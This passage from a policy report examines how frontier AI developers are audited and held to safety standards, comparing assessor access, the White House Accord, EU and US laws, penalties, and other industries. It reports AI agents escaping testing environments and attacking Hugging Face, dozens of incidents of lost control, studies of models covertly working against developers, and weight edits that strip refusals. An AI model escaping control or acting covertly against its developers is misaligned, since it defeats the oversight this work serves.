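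| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | The dates hold up even if some of the records are unreliable | An elaborate deception using systems the auditor still has to trust |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would materially change the result | No significant use took place without the safeguards | Only deception too minor to matter |

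AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so for now no auditor can promise to catch a developer determined to lie. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because many breaches are probably careless, like the February runs, and an AAL-2 audit would have a good chance of finding those, but it would matter a great deal if a developer's survival depended on passing the audit.

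The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess frontier developers and would benefit from a rule requiring more assessments. These contributors also know better than most people what developers refuse to show.

### Developers, rivals and governments as assessors

The easiest check is self-attestation, where the developer signs a statement that it complies. This at least makes someone responsible if the statement is false. But the person who signs may not know the truth. In the example, a compliance officer could honestly attest that internal use began on 2 March, because nobody had told her about the researchers.

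Rivals have the skills to do better and a strong incentive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on the other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. A developer's own tests tend to share its blind spots, so a competitor's tests can find problems it hadn't thought to look for. But a rival also gains from making the results look bad. And although a company might let a competitor question its model, it is unlikely to let one read its request logs or interview its engineers. Musk suggested in 2026 that rivals test each other's models before release, which could catch a dangerous model earlier but still wouldn't show whether the developer had followed its own procedures.

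Government testers have no product to sell, and they may know about threats they can't discuss with companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the two governments as voluntary, and their tests tend to focus on what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI released a version to the public anyway, relying on its safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. Transformer objected that outsiders knew far too little about those safeguards. Buyers and regulators need to know how well the safeguards work, as well as how dangerous the model is without them.

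An outside organisation that assesses several rivals in the same way comes closest to checking a common standard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR reported that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from some exceptions it marked. However, the pilot lasted a month and took place with the companies' consent.

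Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company for weeks or months. They can watch decisions being made and ask about things that never reach an official record. In the example, an embedded assessor might have heard about the February runs over lunch.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

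*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes each organisation's different job. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

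METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and inspect samples of the model's behaviour and the records of OpenAI's monitors. It may also assess the monitors themselves, but that still depends on agreeing the scope.

Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are sound. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting than to auditing, and thezvi makes much the same point.

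Assessors have different limits as well as different jobs. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report from the American public broadcaster NPR. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

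Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lays out the pilot's terms unusually openly. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, can request redactions and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. But it can publish what access it asked for and didn't get, and it will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

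Suppose the invented February runs had happened at OpenAI. None of the four assessors has the job of checking when safeguards took effect, although METR will see the monitoring records for one training run. If an engineer mentioned the early use to Apollo, Apollo would still need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof before publishing it. If Transluce found a problem in a model that OpenAI used only internally, Transluce wouldn't report it publicly.

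### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Messages are also useful because staff write them to each other at the time, which makes them harder to tidy up afterwards than a document prepared for an audit.

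Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI's apparent reason for firing the three was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

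Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The different terms are a problem for any common standard, because when one assessor reports fewer faults than another, readers can't easily tell whether that is because it saw less.

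OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The assessors will see more than outsiders usually have, and OpenAI is giving them this access voluntarily. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why it offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier. The assessors can speak only to approved staff and have no Slack accounts, restrictions that would make it hard for an employee to do any job at OpenAI.

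### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is using first-tier access to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

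The programme is therefore a good deal more open than OpenAI's for METR, but not for everyone.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
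| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspector or end the inspection.

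The first real test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

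METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report, which sounds broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions in the October announcement. Even narrow categories of redaction could cover most of the evidence on a question like this one, because competitors would want the details that show how much AI speeds up research. Redactions had hardly mattered in METR's spring pilot, which examined a different question.

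METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This shows readers roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An expert who might have preferred another interpretation had no way to argue for it.

### Who may audit

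Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and neither programme requires them to choose a strict one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists qualities the company looks for, including expertise in how evaluations go wrong and independence, meaning that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. But Anthropic wrote the list and decided who met it.

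California legislators have proposed two ways for the state to oversee those who check AI developers. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about misconduct. That would make auditors easier to trace, but enrolment wouldn't prove that an auditor can assess a frontier model. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify developers' models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in a lawsuit over an injury. This would give developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general's willingness to remove bad ones.

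Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. Annual checks are reasonable for things that change slowly, such as who has to approve a release. But a year is a long time in the life of a model, and an auditor might not hear about the invented February runs until the following winter. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

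They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. A non-profit would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This goes further than a register because someone would check the auditors' work.

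### Too few auditors

Strict accreditation would further limit the already small number of people qualified to do assessments. One organization, METR, ran the four-company pilot, has six people at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. If all sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments hosted a team of six, they would need 96 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer. Developers are trying to hire the same people and can usually pay more.

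In the Hugging Face investigation, a small team had to review a very large amount of evidence. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at first, and six in total after further invitations. They had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they said the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the team, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. AI may eventually ease the shortage of auditors, but in August it mainly let three people cover material they couldn't have read themselves.

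Specialists can help by taking on parts of an audit, as SecureBio is doing, and funding should help too. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is $200 million a year each, about two and a half times the yearly budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the models it evaluates.

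### When the audited company pays

An auditor that depends on a developer for 60% of its income will find it hard to fail that developer, even if nobody mentions the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that all audits use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for an easy one, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. While auditors are scarce, a strict waiting period has the drawback of excluding people who have just left a developer such as OpenAI and know well where to look for problems there.

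Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, though it is accepting computing power, equipment and office space. But it hopes for broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. For a research organisation, the chance to study unreleased models can be worth as much as a fee.

Pooled fees address auditors' financial dependence on developers more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund would pay the auditors, so an auditor wouldn't lose income for failing a developer. The fund would also assign the auditors, so a developer couldn't punish a critical one by not inviting it back. This only works if developers have to admit whoever the fund sends. The arrangement also gives the people who run the fund a lot of influence.

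Rotating auditors is simpler. An auditor who knows that a successor will soon go through the same records has good reason to be thorough. If a new team needs four months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up about a ninth of a three-year term but a third of a one-year term. A six-week pilot like Transluce's may end before the assessors have learned the systems. Rotation also needs at least two qualified organisations, and METR's workload suggests that two may not always be available.

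Secrecy can undo all of these remedies, because if an honest auditor can't publish the evidence, readers have to trust the auditor much as they had to trust the developer. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reports disclose redactions and limits on access. A common standard could make these practices mandatory. Every report would list what the assessor asked for and didn't get, give a reason for each redaction, and state whether the redacted material affected the conclusions. Transluce already plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

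The full text should also go to someone outside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's unredacted findings, but that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would have no stake in the result and could compare the findings with reports on other developers. For internal-only models, a standard could let developers delay publication for a fixed period, say six months, but not prevent it. Six months is long enough to repair most faults and would probably protect the commercial secrets that go out of date fastest.

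## Making a standard binding

An audit report does not bind a developer by itself. If an assessor finds that staff used a dangerous model four days before its safeguards were ready, the developer can apologise and carry on unless someone can fine it, sue it, stop buying from it or take its model off the market. Several kinds of pressure could make a developer comply, and some work even though no authority covers every developer.

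| Source of force | How it reaches a developer | Does it need a common authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Law that refers to a shared standard | A regulator fines the developer or restricts its model | It needs a government, whose power mostly stops at its own market |
| Law that enforces the developer's own framework | Prosecutors sue when the developer breaks its promises | Same |
| Liability | A victim sues, and the court uses the standard to judge whether the developer was careful enough | No, but it needs a court with power over the developer |
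| Contract | A customer or supplier ends the deal or claims damages | No |
| Insurance | The insurer raises the price or refuses cover | No |
| Investors | They withhold money, or sue over misleading statements | No |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The developer loses whatever membership was worth | No, but it has little effect if the developer can do without the body |
| Publicity | Customers, staff and politicians react | No |

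### Laws in Europe, the United States and Australia

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a shared text legal force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It leaves most of the technical detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

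Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself, so the European Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act. It could then fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how often the Commission will use them.

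California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework, or makes materially false statements about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

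This arrangement discourages precise promises. A developer that promises 20 days of testing breaks the law if it stops after 19, but one that promises "appropriate" testing faces little legal risk. A developer can also avoid a violation by weakening its promise first, as long as it publishes and explains the change. California could solve both problems by requiring every framework to include the thresholds and tests of a named standard. Large developers now only have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

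New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Australia would apply its rules to every frontier developer that wants to operate there. Until July 2026 the government favoured voluntary standards. It then changed course, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes a new office, set up on 15 July, to design the mandatory ones. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* expected legislation early the following year. Under the plan of 10 November, developers would have to:

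- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman, the government hasn't set the penalties or a start date, or said whether directors could be personally liable. The last duty could matter most for a common standard. If the legislation lets the regulator adopt an international test, Australia could make that test binding without passing another law. But "respond to" could mean that a developer only has to explain why it ignored the update.

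### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

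1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as unintended hacking by the models themselves
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
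4. an independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the agreement imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Of the five parts of a working standard, the companies have a broad requirement and a promise of a check, but they still lack a shared measure, a threshold and a consequence.

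The companies agreed on some dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA.

| Date | What should happen by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim" to have had its board committee meet to review compliance |

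The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. During that month, an auditor could check whether a control did what the company said it did, but would have no agreed minimum to judge it against. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could write a different one. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which might eventually make the companies' standards more alike.

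The Accord could gain some legal force indirectly, through American consumer law, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor could face a lawsuit from the Federal Trade Commission or a state, but one that missed the date and said nothing would be harder to sue.

The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill would override only less strict state laws, so states could still set stricter rules. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help the bill, but Trahan's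 Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

### Enforcement so far

An early dispute over SB 53 showed how hard it can be to enforce a framework that the developer wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required for a model with "High" cyber ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. People would also argue about the wording of a common standard, but a standards body could settle each dispute once for every developer.

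California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a bigger test. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their testing environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

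OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to its efforts since July to understand and address the misbehaviour. OpenAI can still contest the state's allegations in court.

The complaint's title page cites two older laws rather than SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other deals with public nuisances. SB 53 would have fit poorly, since it concerns catastrophic risks and nobody has suggested that the attack came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

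He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But courts can count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

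Any court order will bind only OpenAI. If the judge required independent monitoring of every cyber test, Anthropic and Google could continue testing without it, although their lawyers might advise against that. The state may look at them next. In September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentioned that officials were also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

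Other states are also using consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over the risks of ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state also sued Sam Altman personally. By November at least eight states had cases against the company over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These cases have little to do with safety frameworks, but a chief executive who could lose his own money may be more attentive than one whose company faces a small fine.

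### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a developer that cares only about profit if the developer expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests.

| Penalty after detection | Total loss | Detection must be likelier than |
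|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | 33% |
| Surrender of the profit and a $1 million fine | $201 million | 99.5% |
| Surrender of the profit and a fine of 3% of turnover | $800 million | 25% |

A $1 million fine would not deter this developer, even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of turnover would deter it if the chance of detection were above one in three. But 3% is the legal maximum in the EU. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of that, the fine would be $60 million, which would again be too small to deter the developer.

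Making a developer surrender its profit from a breach does little on its own to deter breaches. If a developer makes $200 million from a breach and has to return it only if caught, it loses nothing by trying.

Regulators can also improve deterrence by catching more violations. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of a $600 million fine is $60 million. If assessors and whistleblowers raised the chance to 40%, the expected cost would be $240 million, enough for the rule to deter violations. SB 53 helps by banning retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers and by requiring large developers to let them report anonymously. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee shows a violation of the retaliation ban, the company has to prove it had legitimate, independent reasons for its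 conduct.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A developer might owe a separate $1 million for each of 200 violations, and it might lose customers, or staff who don't want to work for a company that cheats. The gain is also hard to estimate, because a four-week delay could merely postpone some revenue or could drive customers to a rival for good. Most importantly, the calculation ignores the harm to everyone else. It compares the penalty with the developer's gain, so a $600 million fine could stop a fairly harmless shortcut worth $200 million but fail to stop a far more dangerous one worth $1 billion.

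Keeping a model off the market may work better than a fine. If the developer in the example earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it takes in about $11 million a day there. An order to withdraw all its models would cost it roughly $200 million in sales after 18 days. But regulators may be reluctant to issue one, because it would also cut off every hospital and business in Europe that relied on those models.

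### Force without a regulator

Contracts are probably the most practical way to bind developers that answer to different governments. Without either government passing a law, a bank in Singapore could require an American developer to meet version 2 of a standard and report incidents within three days, and could reserve the right to stop paying if the developer fails to do either.

Payment cards show how far contracts can spread a standard. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council to maintain common rules for protecting card data. The card companies put those rules in their contracts with banks, and the banks put them in their contracts with shops. Shops almost everywhere have to follow them because few can afford to refuse cards. Frontier developers similarly depend on suppliers of computing power, which could put safety standards in their contracts. But Google,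 Microsoft and Amazon run the largest cloud services and also build frontier models or invest in companies that do, so they would be enforcing the standards against themselves and their partners.

Governments can use contracts too. US agencies already have to write the Trump administration's principles on political neutrality into their contracts for language models, and they could add a safety standard in the same way. But a developer can turn down the business, and the terms usually cover the product the customer buys, not the models the developer uses internally.

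Insurers can make a standard a condition of coverage. They have good reason to check compliance, since they pay when something goes wrong. But they set premiums using data on past losses, and none exists for an epidemic started with a model's help. Such an epidemic could also cost more than any insurer could pay. In 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from their business policies, which would give them less reason to check on developers. The largest developers might also choose to go without insurance.

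Investors can demand compliance before they invest, which gives them power over a company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres. However, they share in the $200 million when a developer gets away with breaking a rule. Their interests change once a company sells shares to the public, because American law lets buyers of new shares sue if the offer documents contain a materially false statement. A false claim to meet a safety standard could then be very expensive.

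A standard can also affect lawsuits by people a model has harmed. Courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. The court held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that met a weak common standard could therefore still lose in court, and one that ignored a good standard would probably have a harder case to defend.

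Publicity is the simplest way to enforce a standard, but it wasn't enough to make every company that signed the Seoul commitments publish a safety framework on time. It works only when outsiders have evidence to publicise, and it works best on companies that sell to consumers or compete for idealistic staff.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

Other industries have tried regulating themselves for decades, with very different results. The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to accept the programme's codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. In the early years, members reported their own progress, and the programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties.

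In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared each company's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than other companies, and in some of the tests they improved more slowly. Because the companies chose whether to join, the study can't prove that the programme caused this, but it gives little reason to expect a standard without penalties to work.

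Later research on the programme was mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) adjusted for companies' choice to join and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. But in a separate study the same year, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, voluntary standards should do more to stop agents deleting a developer's own files than to stop models helping with biological weapons.

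The comparison with the chemical industry is imperfect in two ways. The Accord's signatories have promised outside audits, which Responsible Care originally lacked, so their scheme could do better. But American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, which let King and Lenox check the results. Nobody publishes comparable yearly figures for how dangerous each developer's models are.

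Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them belong to it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Executives see one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

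American reactors ran at 56% of full capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and serious equipment problems became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. The government regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that electricity deregulation and changes of ownership raised plants' output by about 10%.

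INPO also had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a company wouldn't listen. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. The plant couldn't reopen without the government's approval, which gave INPO's criticism far more weight than before.

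Frontier developers don't have that kind of regulator, and they compete much more directly. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another, and they knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. An AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident, although a bad enough accident could bring strict rules for everybody. INPO could also compare plants that did the same job year after year, whereas a developer's next model may have abilities that no previous model had.

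FINRA, the brokers' body that the planned AI authority is modelled on, has much more legal support than either programme. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry. Its largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021.

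Even with these powers, misconduct persists. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study doesn't measure how much worse things would be without FINRA, but it does show the value of public records, which let the researchers trace individual offenders from one firm to the next.

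FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one with little effect on the market or its own budget. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would struggle if it lost one of its three founders, and an expelled founder could keep selling its models because no law would require it to belong. Congress could make membership compulsory, but the Authority would then need a government agency to oversee it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't have the final word on who may stay in business.

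## How fragmentation affects compliance

Expulsion from a scheme is a weak threat when a developer can join another or operate without one. The table shows which schemes the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have joined. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

| Developer | Home | Published framework | EU Code | White House Accord | Paris declaration | Planned industry body |
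|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | US | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | US | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not expected at first |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No | No | No |
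| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | China | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Left out** | | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

If each developer has one frontier model, then published frameworks, the EU Code and the Accord each leave out 44% of frontier models, and the Paris declaration and the planned industry body each leave out 67%. Weighting the models by number of users would change these figures. Counting more Chinese developers would raise all five, because no Chinese company has joined any of the schemes.

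Makers of open-weight models appear especially rarely in the table. Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese companies are best known for such models, but no scheme includes more than one of the five. In the Government of the Netherlands' text of the Paris declaration, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. But they don't promise to prevent it, and their commitment to shutdown mechanisms covers only models within their control, which excludes copies on other people's computers.

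The number of signatories can be misleading. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies plus xAI, which signed only part of the Code, but the safety chapter matters only to the few that build the most advanced models. Meta stayed out because it found the Code too restrictive, and xAI described the chapters it didn't sign as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Both must still comply with the EU AI Act, but the Commission may have to judge a different kind of evidence for each company outside the Code.

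Other large companies have also adopted some schemes but not others. Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks and signed the Code. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House ceremony, but neither company signed the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Promises, disclosures and conduct

A developer can join a scheme without complying with it. It could promise to protect its model's weights, publish a description of its security, or keep thieves out, without doing the other two. Three attempts to measure compliance have mostly measured promises and disclosures.

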